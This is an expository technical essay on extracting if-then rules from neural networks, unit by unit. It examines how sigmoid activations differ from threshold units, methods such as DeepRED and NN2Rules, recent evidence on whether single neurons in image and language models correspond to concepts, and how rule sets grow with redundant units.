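When the net input z is positive, a threshold unit has an activation of 1, and a logistic unit falls short of it by 1 − 1/(1+e^(−z)), which simplifies to 1/(1+e^z). When z is negative, the threshold unit has an activation of 0, and the logistic unit exceeds it by 1/(1+e^(−z)). One formula covers both cases:

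gap = 1/(1 + e^|z|)

The sigmoid and the threshold differ by 0.27 when |z| is 1, 0.12 when it is 2, 0.047 when it is 3 and 0.007 when it is 5.

In the five-input example, eight combinations of inputs make y true. Six of them give a net input of 1, so a logistic unit has an activation of 0.73. The other two give a net input of 5 and an activation of 0.993. This difference doesn't matter if the unit is an output with a cutoff of 0.5, but if it is a hidden unit, the next layer receives 0.73 in six of the eight cases where the rules give a 1.

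### How the gaps add up

A later unit multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, so it multiplies each gap too. If the rules treat every incoming unit as fully on or off, they get the later unit's net input wrong by at most

|w₁| × gap₁ + |w₂| × gap₂ + … + |wₙ| × gapₙ

The unit's margin is the distance between zero and the net input that the rules assume. If the sum above is smaller than the margin, the unit's actual net input is on the side of zero that the rules predict.

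This explains why the earlier network predicted y although none of its three rules applied. The gaps at its hidden units were 0.27, 0.007 and 0.27, and each unit had a weight of 2, so the total error was 1.09, which exceeded the margin of 1.

The sum is a worst case, because gaps can cancel. A unit at 0.73 and another at 0.27, with equal weights, contribute as much as one unit fully on and one fully off. But the gaps don't cancel when all the incoming units are on. In a KBANN network, each required condition has a weight of 4, and the margin is 2 when they all hold. Suppose each of a rule's P conditions is itself the conclusion of another rule, with an activation of 0.88. Each one lowers the net input by about 0.48, leaving 2 − 0.48P. With four conditions this is 0.09. With five it is −0.38, so the unit is off although every condition holds, and the logistic network departs from the rules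 it was built from even before training.

Large margins keep errors from building up over many layers. Suppose every unit has a margin of at least 5 and the sizes of its incoming weights add up to at most 55. The gaps in the first hidden layer are at most 0.007, which shifts the next layer's net inputs by less than 0.4. Even if those net inputs shifted by 1, they would still be at least 4 from zero, where the gap is at most 0.018, so the net inputs in the following layer would shift by at most 55 × 0.018, or 0.99. The shift therefore stays below 1, however many layers the network has.

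### A rule that no cutoff can repair

An output unit y might have a bias of −5 and a weight of 4 from each of three hidden units. Its net input is −1 when only one hidden unit is fully on and 3 when two are, so the on-off rule is "y if at least 2 of {h1, h2, h3}".

If all three hidden units have activations of 0.45, the rule counts them all as off, but the net input is 12 × 0.45 − 5 = 0.4 and the network predicts y. If the activations are 0.6, 0.6 and nearly 0, the rule counts two units as on and predicts y, but the net input is about −0.2 and the network does not predict y.

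The output unit turns on when the three activations add up to more than 1.25. A different bias would move this cutoff, but no cutoff matches the rule for every set of activations. Activations of 0.51, 0.51 and 0 count as two units on but add up to 1.02, while activations of 1, 0.49 and 0.49 count as one unit on but add up to 1.98. A cutoff that matched the rule would have to be both below 1.02 and at least 1.98.

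How much this matters depends on how often a network's activations fall in the middle of their range. Craven wrote that graded activations are common but gave no figures. Towell and Shavlik also cited no measurements when they defended the on-off assumption in 1993. They argued that a slight change to the logistic function makes it approximate a step.

### What steepening changes

The change that Towell and Shavlik had in mind uses a slope parameter s:

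activation = 1/(1 + e^(−sz))

The steepness s is normally 1. Multiplying every weight and the bias by s turns the net input z into sz, so making the curve five times steeper is the same as making the weights and bias five times larger. With s = 5, a z of 1 gives an activation of 0.993 instead of 0.73.

In the "2 of 3" network, a net input of −0.2 gives a hidden unit an activation of 0.45. With s = 5 in the hidden units, that activation drops to 0.27. Three such units then give the output a net input of about −1.8, so the network no longer predicts y. It now agrees with the rule only because its answer has changed. The rule depends only on whether each net input is above zero, so it stays the same and describes the original network no better than before.

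Steepening therefore changes the network to fit the rules. It can also make the network less accurate, which is one reason to retrain the biases afterwards, as MofN does. Retraining reduces the error on the training examples, but it doesn't restore the original network's answers, including its mistakes.

### When the most active output wins

In a network with several classes, the output unit with the highest activation wins, even if it is not on. If its activation is only 0.4, rules that treat each output as on or off predict no class. If two outputs have net inputs of 0.4 and 1, the rules for both classes fire without showing which class wins.

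This problem has an exact solution. The logistic function always rises, so class A has a higher output than class B whenever its net input is larger. The difference between the two net inputs is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, with each weight equal to A's weight minus B's. One can therefore extract rules for an imaginary threshold unit that compares A with B. With ten classes, there are 45 such pairs, and a rule for class A has to combine nine comparisons. The resulting rules are longer, but they add no new approximation at the output. Craven notes that Thrun's interval analysis can handle such comparisons directly.

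### What the theory of circuits adds

In *On the Computational Power of Sigmoid versus Boolean Threshold Circuits*, Maass, Schnitger and Sontag compared how many sigmoid units and how many threshold units it takes to compute the same true-or-false function. The function takes two equal groups of inputs and is true when exactly one group has a majority of its inputs on. Five sigmoid units in two layers can compute it for groups of any size. No fixed number of threshold units in two layers can do so, though the proven minimum grows more slowly than the logarithm of the group size.

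A version of their construction with simple numbers shows why this matters for rule extraction. Let u be the share of the first group that is on, minus ½, and let v be the same for the second group. Each is positive if its group has a majority (with an odd number of inputs, there are no ties). Exactly one group has a majority when u and v have opposite signs, which is also when u − v is further from zero than u + v. The network has four logistic hidden units with these net inputs:

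- h1: u − v − 2
- h2: v − u − 2
- h3: u + v − 2
- h4: −u − v − 2

In this part of the logistic curve, the slope increases with the net input, so raising h1's net input and lowering h2's by the same amount increases the sum of their activations. The further u − v is from zero, the larger that sum is. The same holds for h3, h4 and u + v. An output unit that compares h1 + h2 with h3 + h4 therefore gives the right answer. If the first group is entirely on and the second entirely off, h1 and h2 have activations of 0.27 and 0.05, which sum to 0.32. h3 and h4 both have activations of 0.12, which sum to 0.24, so the output is on.

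The hidden units' net inputs never rise above −1, so a local method that treats the units as thresholds would count them all as always off and predict an output that never changes, even though the network computes the function perfectly. Close votes produce much smaller differences between the two sums, so with large groups the output unit needs large weights to produce a clear output.

Maass and colleagues also proved that sigmoid and threshold networks can compute exactly the same functions if the number of layers is fixed and the number of units and the size of the weights grow at most polynomially with the number of inputs. The proof replaces each sigmoid unit with a staircase of threshold units that have the same weights but different biases. For example, twenty threshold units could switch on as the logistic activation passes 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975, with each adding 0.05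 to the total. The total is never more than 0.025 from the true activation. With enough steps, the errors are too small to change the output.

The equivalence assumes that the output activations for "true" and "false" differ by a noticeable amount. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) shows that without this requirement, two-layer sigmoid networks with small weights can be exponentially smaller than small-weight threshold networks that compute the same function.

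Other results show smaller savings. In *Analog Versus Discrete Neural Networks*, DasGupta and Schnitger (1996) found functions that two smooth units can compute, but for which the number of threshold units needed is at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs. In their 1999 survey, *On the Computational Power of Analog Neural Networks*, they concluded that graded activations help with true-or-false problems, "but apparently by not too much".

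The 2026 paper also gives an example with parity, the function that González used to test local rules. One sigmoid unit adds up all n inputs with weights of 1/n. Its activation is 0.5 if no input is on and rises to 0.73 if all are. With eight inputs, the activation is 0.593 if three are on, 0.622 if four are and 0.651 if five are. The units in the next layer receive only this activation, and together they determine whether the number of inputs that are on is odd. The number of connections grows only in proportion to n, which is impossible for threshold networks with a fixed number of layers. A threshold unit in place of the sigmoid unit would indicate only whether any input is on.

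*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* gives a sigmoid network that checks whether two lists of n bits share a 1 in an odd number of positions, using on the order of √(n log n) units. Threshold networks need at least on the order of n units for the same function. The sigmoid network packs many bits into a single activation and extracts them later, which requires enormous precision.

These networks rule out any general guarantee that one on-off condition per unit is enough. But theorists designed them by hand, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar. The staircase result also suggests a remedy, allowing several conditions per unit.

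### Several cut points per unit

NeuroRule allowed more than two levels per unit, but it replaced the network's activations with those levels. DeepRED, which Zilke developed in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, leaves the network unchanged. It is based on CRED, Sato and Tsukimoto's method for networks with one hidden layer.

CRED runs the training examples through the network, records the hidden units' activations, and uses C4.5 to learn a decision tree that predicts the network's output from them. C4.5 can split a numerical feature at any value, so it sets the cut points itself. In Zilke's example, the tree gives the rule "class 1 if h2 is above 0.5 and h1 is at most 0.6".

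CRED next learns a tree for each of these conditions, using the network's inputs. In one tree, h2 is above 0.5 if input i0 is above 0.5, or if i0 is at most 0.5 and i1 is a or b. In the other, h1 is at most 0.6 if i0 is at most 0.4. CRED substitutes these conditions into the first rule and deletes combinations that cannot occur, such as i0 being both above 0.5 and at most 0.4. The two remaining rules predict class 1 if i0 is at most 0.4 and i1 is a, and if i0 is at most 0.4 and i1 is b.

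DeepRED repeats this for every hidden layer, working backwards from the output. If a tree uses two cut points on the same unit, DeepRED builds a separate tree for each in the layer below. At the output, it records the class the network predicts as 1 and all the others as 0, so an activation of 0.4 counts as 1 if it is the highest.

Zilke reports that on several tasks DeepRED's rules did better than rules C4.5 learned from the network's answers. But each tree in DeepRED is an approximation, so errors can accumulate from layer to layer. The number of intermediate rules can also grow exponentially with the number of layers, and DeepRED ran out of memory or time on many networks with only two hidden layers.

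Cut points also describe some units poorly. A single unit with weights of 1 and −1 can determine whether one number is larger than another, but Zilke points out that C4.5 may need a split for every training example to describe the same boundary. The "2 of 3" network has the same problem because its output depends on the sum of three activations.

An m-of-n rule over many cut points can describe that sum. With the twenty-step staircase, each of the three hidden units has twenty conditions, such as "h1 is above 0.025", and the output is on if at least 26 of the 60 conditions hold. Three activations of 0.45 satisfy 27 conditions, while activations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 satisfy 24, so the rule now gives the correct output in both cases. But a list of 60 conditions is no easier to understand than "the activations add up to more than 1.25".

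### Units without an upper limit

Most networks no longer use sigmoids in their hidden layers. Craven noted that the local approach applies only to logistic and hyperbolic-tangent units, because only they can approximate thresholds. A ReLU's activation equals its net input whenever that is positive, so it has no upper plateau. A unit that is "on" can output 0.01 or 50, and there is no fixed value of 1 to measure a gap from. If the hidden units in the "2 of 3" network were ReLUs, a single one with an activation of 2 would turn the output on.

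The on-off description fits the off state of a ReLU better than that of a sigmoid, because a ReLU that is off has an activation of exactly zero and contributes nothing to the next layer. GELU, a smooth variant that GPT-2 uses, lacks this advantage because its activation is slightly below zero for moderately negative net inputs.

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, extract exact rules from ReLU networks by recording a formula for each unit instead of just "on" or "off". Their example is a network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Each colour and size is a separate input of 0 or 1, and there are two hidden units:

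- n1 = ReLU(4 red + yellow + small + 2 medium + 2 big − 5)
- n2 = ReLU(3 red + 2 yellow + 2 small + 3 medium + 3 big − 5)

The output is on if n1 + n2 − 1 is above zero. A tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so n1 simplifies to "medium + big" if the tomato is red, and to 0 if it is yellow. NN2Rules stores each unit as a list of pairs, each containing a condition on the inputs and the formula that holds under it. To describe a unit in the next layer, it combines the conditions of the incoming units, adds their weighted formulas, and finds where the total is positive. Here the total is 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big, and −1 for all others. The resulting rule is "ripe if red and either medium or big".

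Both hidden units in this example happen to have activations of exactly 0 or 1, so thresholds would have worked too. The formulas are needed when a unit's activation varies while it is on. Lal and Mithal's method is local because it goes through the network unit by unit, but its intermediate descriptions contain arithmetic as well as logic.

Lal and Mithal tested their method on four data sets, using networks with hidden layers of six and three units. The full rule lists always agree with the network. They also made shorter lists by dropping every rule that matched no training example, and compared these lists with a simple version of Trepan that did not generate new cases.

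| Data set | Rules in full list | Rules in shorter list | Fidelity of shorter list | Same, where the network is wrong | Trepan, where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 38.5% |

MofN's rules rarely reproduced a network's mistakes, and the last two columns are relevant to that weakness. The full NN2Rules lists reproduce all of the mistakes. The shorter lists reproduce them reliably on only two of the data sets, and on Nursery they do worse than the Trepan trees. The networks made few mistakes on the last two data sets (the percentages are consistent with 32 on Nursery and 13 on Cars), so a handful of cases can change those figures considerably.

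NN2Rules is exact, but it accepts only inputs with a fixed set of values, so Lal and Mithal had to sort numbers such as age into three ranges before training. It also processes the features in a fixed order, which can break one general rule into several narrow ones.

Lal and Mithal say that DeepRED assumes nearly on-off units. That seems too strict, since DeepRED's trees can place cut points anywhere in a unit's range, including a ReLU's. However, its rules for a ReLU network would be approximate, while those of NN2Rules are exact.

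### Whether different levels carry different content

Even when fidelity requires cut points, they help a reader only if the levels they separate mean different things. Several recent studies have looked for such differences.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides the activations of units in image-recognition networks into ranges and looks for concepts that describe each range separately. In ResNet18, a network with ReLUs, the lowest ranges were often "unspecialized", meaning they matched no particular concept and covered nearly all the images. This fits the idea that a unit carries little information when it is off. In DenseNet161, the activations studied could also be negative, and those close to zero fell in the middle ranges. The central range was unspecialized 95% of the time. A single cutoff suits such a unit poorly because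 it would put the uninformative activations on the same side as some of the informative ones.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts produce different, roughly bell-shaped distributions of activations within the same neuron. It therefore assigns concepts to ranges of activation instead of to whole neurons. Its neurons are single numbers in the output of a transformer layer, so they are not quite hidden units in the sense used here. The method also requires inputs that people have labelled with concepts.

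Bell-shaped distributions overlap, which limits how exact a condition based on a range can be. Suppose a unit's activations average 1 for one concept and 2 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. A cut point at 1.5 would misclassify about 16% of each concept's examples.

*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) found useful information in the middle of output units' activation range. Images with middling activations included mislabelled examples and counterexamples to spurious patterns, which are features that usually accompany a class without defining it. Someone who looked only at the images with the highest activations could easily miss these cases, and so miss that the network relies on such a pattern.

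These studies are good evidence that the size of an activation often carries information about the input. They are weaker evidence that the network uses this information, because a difference between two activation levels affects the output only if later units respond to it. One can test this by moving an activation from one range to another and checking whether the output changes.

Many current methods still use a single activation level. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a feature of a sparse autoencoder as active whenever its activation is above zero. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) selects images that strongly activate a neuron, proposes a concept from them, and then tests it. A concept could pass this test even if the neuron also responds to something else at half its maximum activation.

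## Whether single hidden units correspond to concepts

A rule for a hidden unit can be accurate with enough cut points or formulas, but a reader may still not know what the unit stands for. Craven doubted that hidden units are usually "locally meaningful".

"Meaningful" can refer to three properties. A unit is selective if it responds to only one concept. It is influential if changing its activation changes behaviour that depends on the concept. It is describable if a person can say what it does, precisely enough for someone else to predict it. A unit can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a unit might respond only to dogs and have no effect on the output, because no later unit uses its activation. The unit h1 in the earlier example, which is on when x1 and x2 are true, might be influential even if people have no word for that combination.

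Local extraction needs units that influence the network's output, because a rule about a unit with no effect doesn't help explain what the network does. The units must also be describable if people are to read the rules. Most of the early evidence is about selectivity, which is easier to measure than influence or describability.

### Selectivity in image networks

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared units in image-recognition networks with 1,197 visual concepts. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The units were in convolutional layers, where a unit applies the same weights at every position in the image and so has a whole map of activations. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and highlighted the regions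 above that level. They then calculated

score = area in both the highlighted regions and the concept ÷ area in either

and called the unit a detector for the concept if the score was above 0.04.

This standard is lenient. If the highlighted regions and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77. The threshold is still well above chance, since a unit that highlighted 0.5% of pixels at random would score about 0.003 for a concept covering 1% of them. A "lamp detector" therefore responds to lamps far more than chance predicts, but may also respond strongly to many other things. The score also ignores the other 99.5% of the unit's activations.

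People checked some of the labels by looking at the regions that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, they agreed with an existing human-written label for 194 of 256 units. Among those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels. In the first layer, they agreed with the human label for 57 of 96 units and accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the data set had few labels for simple patterns. More than one good label can fit the same unit. For one unit, people had written "windows" and the automatic method chose "chequered".

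Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that they were not. If that were generally true, it would be pointless to organise an explanation around units.

The test rotates the axes of a layer. If two units have activations a and b, rotating by 45 degrees gives the new values (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. If a is high for lamps and b is high for dogs, a + b is high for both. The rotation loses no information, and the next layer can undo it, so the network's outputs stay the same. But when Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the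 work, reports a significant drop in two networks.

This is strong evidence that concepts in those networks line up with single units more than chance would explain. However, the comparison is only between units and random directions. Directions chosen to match concepts, such as the features learned by a sparse autoencoder, could still match them better than units do.

### What happens when a unit is removed

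Researchers test a unit's influence by ablation, setting its activation to zero or to its average and seeing what changes. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity in an image network was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell without it. Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They found that removing one unit barely changed overall accuracy but sharply reduced accuracy on particular classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, a fall from 80% to 30% on one class would lower overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

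Choosing the right measure does not help if other units can do the same job. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) give an example from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, in which they looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter for the same predictions. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's most likely next word is "essential", but it is "crucial" when the six neurons are removed.

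They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they change more. They count a group as necessary if removing it gives a divergence of at least 0.7, and as sufficient if keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers gives at most 0.2. On random passages ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping them, along with four neurons that matter for many kinds of text, and removing the roughly 86,000 others in those layers gave 0.053.

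Then they removed the six neurons one at a time, with the rest of those layers still switched off. The divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 each time, about the same as with all six in place. But after all six were removed, adding back one particular neuron reduced the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Someone who removed only single neurons would have concluded that none of them mattered.

Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". An m-of-n rule can express that the group tolerates losing any one member, but the members' votes are unequal, so a weighted sum would fit better. The group also resembles the case that Craven took from Weigend, in which many units together represent a smaller number of derived features. Six accurate rules, one for each neuron, would not show that the neurons share a single job.

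Other groups have less redundancy. In one group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Automatic descriptions and how to test them

A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many for people to describe by hand. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL from passages that activated them. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations on other text from the description alone, and the description's score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations. According to Cammarata, who started the project, about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the person rating it could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

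A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, or that the method failed to find one. One likely cause of low scores is that many neurons respond to several things. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. A method that writes one description per neuron does badly on such neurons. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) therefore allows several descriptions and scores how varied a neuron's responses are. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single pass with several cooperating AI agents.

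A description can also miss a neuron's effect if it covers only what activates the neuron. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama that makes the word "John" more likely both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, based on when it activates, doesn't mention John. The two prompts have little in common, but this is not much of a problem for rule extraction. The rule for the neuron needs an "or" in its conditions, and the later rule that uses the neuron can be simple.

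Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging, but a neuron that rarely contributes two concepts at once could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

Tigges and colleagues used stricter tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. They first grouped each neuron's activations by the neurons that caused them and the later neurons that used them. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

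- A model that had only the description predicted whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Replacing the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from the description recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, out of the most that such a replacement could recover.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

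The 95% figure comes from the easiest test, because comparing with random text is as lenient here as it was for the rules about attention features. The written texts are better evidence that a description identifies a real cause of high activation, although the neuron may also respond to something the description omits. The 73% figure is the most relevant to rules because it measures whether the description can replace the neuron while the model runs.

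All three tests concentrate on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues reply that the weak ones matter little. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations for each token, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. But the model is a mixture of experts, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and the test did not touch one sub-network that is always active. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons to stay within it, so weak activations are harder to dismiss in those models.

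The choice of text matters too, because a neuron's description could be accurate on ordinary text but wrong in the unusual situations where a model behaves in ways nobody expected. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate such behaviour.

Cammarata gives the most optimistic overall estimate. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, since the two can have different roles. The 90% isn't comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, which measures how well descriptions predicted activations, because the newer figure depends on what a person is willing to call one job. One of Cammarata's neurons first detected the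 letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the combination, but someone who knew only the name "iy" would predict the neuron's behaviour badly.

### Circuits made of single neurons

The best recent evidence for local extraction concerns the influence of units on a model's behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, which are small parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. They asked whether a circuit made of neurons has to be larger than one made of a sparse autoencoder's learned features.

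Their main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents", or "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked the neurons by estimated effect, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average activations. Two numbers describe the result:

- **Faithfulness** is the share of the model's preference for the right verb form that remains when only the circuit works normally.
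- **Completeness** is the share that remains when everything except the circuit works normally. Despite the name, lower is better.

Suppose the whole model scores "are" 4 points higher than "is", and the difference is 0 when every neuron is at its average. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.6 points, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives a difference of 0.4 points, the circuit's completeness is 0.1.

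With about 200 neurons, both scores were nearly perfect in Llama-3.1-8B, and circuits made of learned features did no better. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because they used the wrong baseline, the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which mix all of a layer's hidden units together, instead of the hidden units' own activations. That choice made the circuits about 100 times larger. Better estimates of each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap.

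This removes one of the main reasons for giving up on units. Using neurons requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. But a small circuit may still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues also ranked the connections among 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%. That is an average of 100 inputs per neuron, far more than a person could follow in a rule.

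Their other example shows how much a reader can learn from single neurons. They asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing just one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

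The groups have clearer names than the neurons in them. The "Dallas" group consists of one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons is for words ending in "un". As groups, these neurons may stand for Dallas or Austin, but a rule about any one of them would need a different name. The explanation leaves out the other 234 important neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

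It is also unclear how much of a model's behaviour such circuits can cover. Shilov and colleagues tested their groups on 10 million new prompts. A group of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of these prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of the prompts had a group that explained twelve or more of the model's 32 layers. The true share could be higher, because the method analyses only the last token of each prompt and misses groups that its training text rarely activates.

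Single neurons are useful for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a neuron can be useful for detecting a concept even if it misses many cases of it.

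### Which layers and which training

In image networks, single units correspond to concepts more often in later layers. Bau and colleagues found mostly colour and texture detectors in AlexNet's first two layers, and many more object and part detectors in the last one. Networks trained to recognise places had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects worth detecting. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

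High accuracy doesn't guarantee readable units. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes while learning. Other design changes seem to help. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, when almost none had been before. This is one researcher's judgement, but it suggests that some units are unreadable because of the network's design.

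Neurons can also keep the same function as training continues. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the neurons that process the subject in verb agreement. In one model, pythia-1b, the smallest set that provided half of the control had 42 neurons after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000 and 41 after 50,000. The paper finds a general trend towards fewer neurons, though these three figures do not fall steadily. Of the 21 neurons in the set at 18,000 steps, 20 were still in it at 50,000 steps and 18 at the end of training. This gives some support to Towell and Shavlik's assumption that units keep their meanings, although this network did not start from rules.

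Networks trained to be sparse come closest to what local extraction needs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a circuit of 11 neurons with a faithfulness of 0.95. Some of its neurons respond to words such as "for" and "something", one represents a character's hunger, and others promote the word "eat". Making the hunger neuron's activation strongly negative made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs more likely. This neuron is selective, influential and describable, but it is a single example from a network built to have such neurons.

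In ordinary language models, the assumption that single units correspond to concepts works best for frequent tasks with precise answers, such as grammatical agreement, set phrases and closing brackets. Shilov and colleagues suggest that dedicating a group of neurons to such a task uses up capacity but protects the task from interference. Even for these tasks, a rule is often better written in terms of the whole group than of any single neuron in it. Retrieval and computation made up only 3.7% of the groups that Shilov and colleagues classified, and most prompts had no group.

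None of this evidence comes from the small networks that Craven studied, which had a few dozen hidden units or fewer. Cammarata found that neurons in smaller versions of InceptionV1 covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated ones. If the same is true of much smaller networks, their units might have broad meanings that can still be named. Nobody appears to have repeated the modern tests on networks that small.

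## Whether rule sets grow with the network or with the concept

Craven's remaining claim is that local rule sets may grow with the network even when the larger network has learned nothing more complex. Simple arithmetic shows that this can happen, but it is harder to say how often it happens in trained networks, because most of the experiments were designed to answer other questions.

### The same function with ten times the units

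Suppose a network of threshold units computes "x1 and x2" with a single hidden unit, h. The output unit, y, has a weight of 10 from h and a bias of −5.5, so its net input is 4.5 when h is on and −5.5 when h is off. Local extraction gives two rules:

- h if x1 and x2
- y if h

Now replace h with ten copies of itself. Each copy keeps h's incoming weights and bias, but has an outgoing weight of 1 instead of 10. When x1 and x2 are true, the ten copies together contribute 10, as h did, so the output's net input is the same as before for every input. (This also holds for logistic units, because the copies always have equal activations.)

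A local method now has ten hidden units to describe. At least six copies must be active to overcome the bias of −5.5, so the output rule becomes "y if at least 6 of {h1, …, h10}". The rule set has grown from two rules with three literals to 11 rules with 30 literals. A method that writes only conjunctive rules needs 210 output rules, one for each choice of six copies out of ten. With 20 copies, each with a weight of 0.5, it needs 125,970.

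One short rule, "y if h1", could replace all 210, because the ten copies are always on or off together. But a local method examines the output unit separately from the hidden units, so it allows for all 1,024 combinations of the copies, although only two ever occur.

The growth disappears from the final rules, because substituting "x1 and x2" for each copy turns all 210 output rules into the same one, "y if x1 and x2". So in this example the size of the network affects the intermediate rules and the work of extraction, but not the description in terms of the inputs. The growth is still a serious drawback, because the intermediate rules are the advantage of local extraction over a method like Trepan, which doesn't provide them.

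### Many units, few features

Trained networks seldom contain exact copies of a hidden unit. Craven takes a more realistic case from Weigend, in which many hidden units together represent a smaller number of derived features. Weigend's *On Overfitting and the Effective Number of Hidden Units* (1993) distinguishes the number of hidden units a network has from the number it effectively uses. Ten exact copies of a unit, for example, count as one effective unit.

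*Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) found a similar pattern in much larger networks trained to classify images. A network that keeps only a large enough random subset of the units in its last hidden layer still classifies almost all its training images correctly, and the whole layer's activations can be reconstructed almost perfectly from that subset. The paper calls such subsets clones. According to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), which restates the result, a clone needs about 50 units for a version of the MNIST handwritten digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

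The intrinsic dimension of the layer's activations, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to specify them, was even lower, at 2, 12 and 14 for the three data sets. If a layer for CIFAR-100 had 2,000 units, a local method would describe all of them, even though any 200 would carry nearly the same information. Clones appeared only in networks that were wide enough and trained to perform as well as possible, but those are often the networks people want explained. Neither paper extracts rules, however, and an intrinsic dimension of 14 doesn't mean there are 14 features with short descriptions.

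One reply to Craven is to merge duplicate units before extracting rules. Exact copies can easily be replaced by a single unit whose outgoing weights are the sums of theirs, so ten weights of 1 become one weight of 10. Near-copies can also be merged. If two units' activations never differ by more than 0.05, moving an outgoing weight of 4 from one to the other changes the receiving unit's net input by at most 0.2, which is harmless if that unit's margin is always larger. Pruning can also remove surplus units, and some training penalties switch them off, so networks of different initial sizes end up with about the same number of active units.

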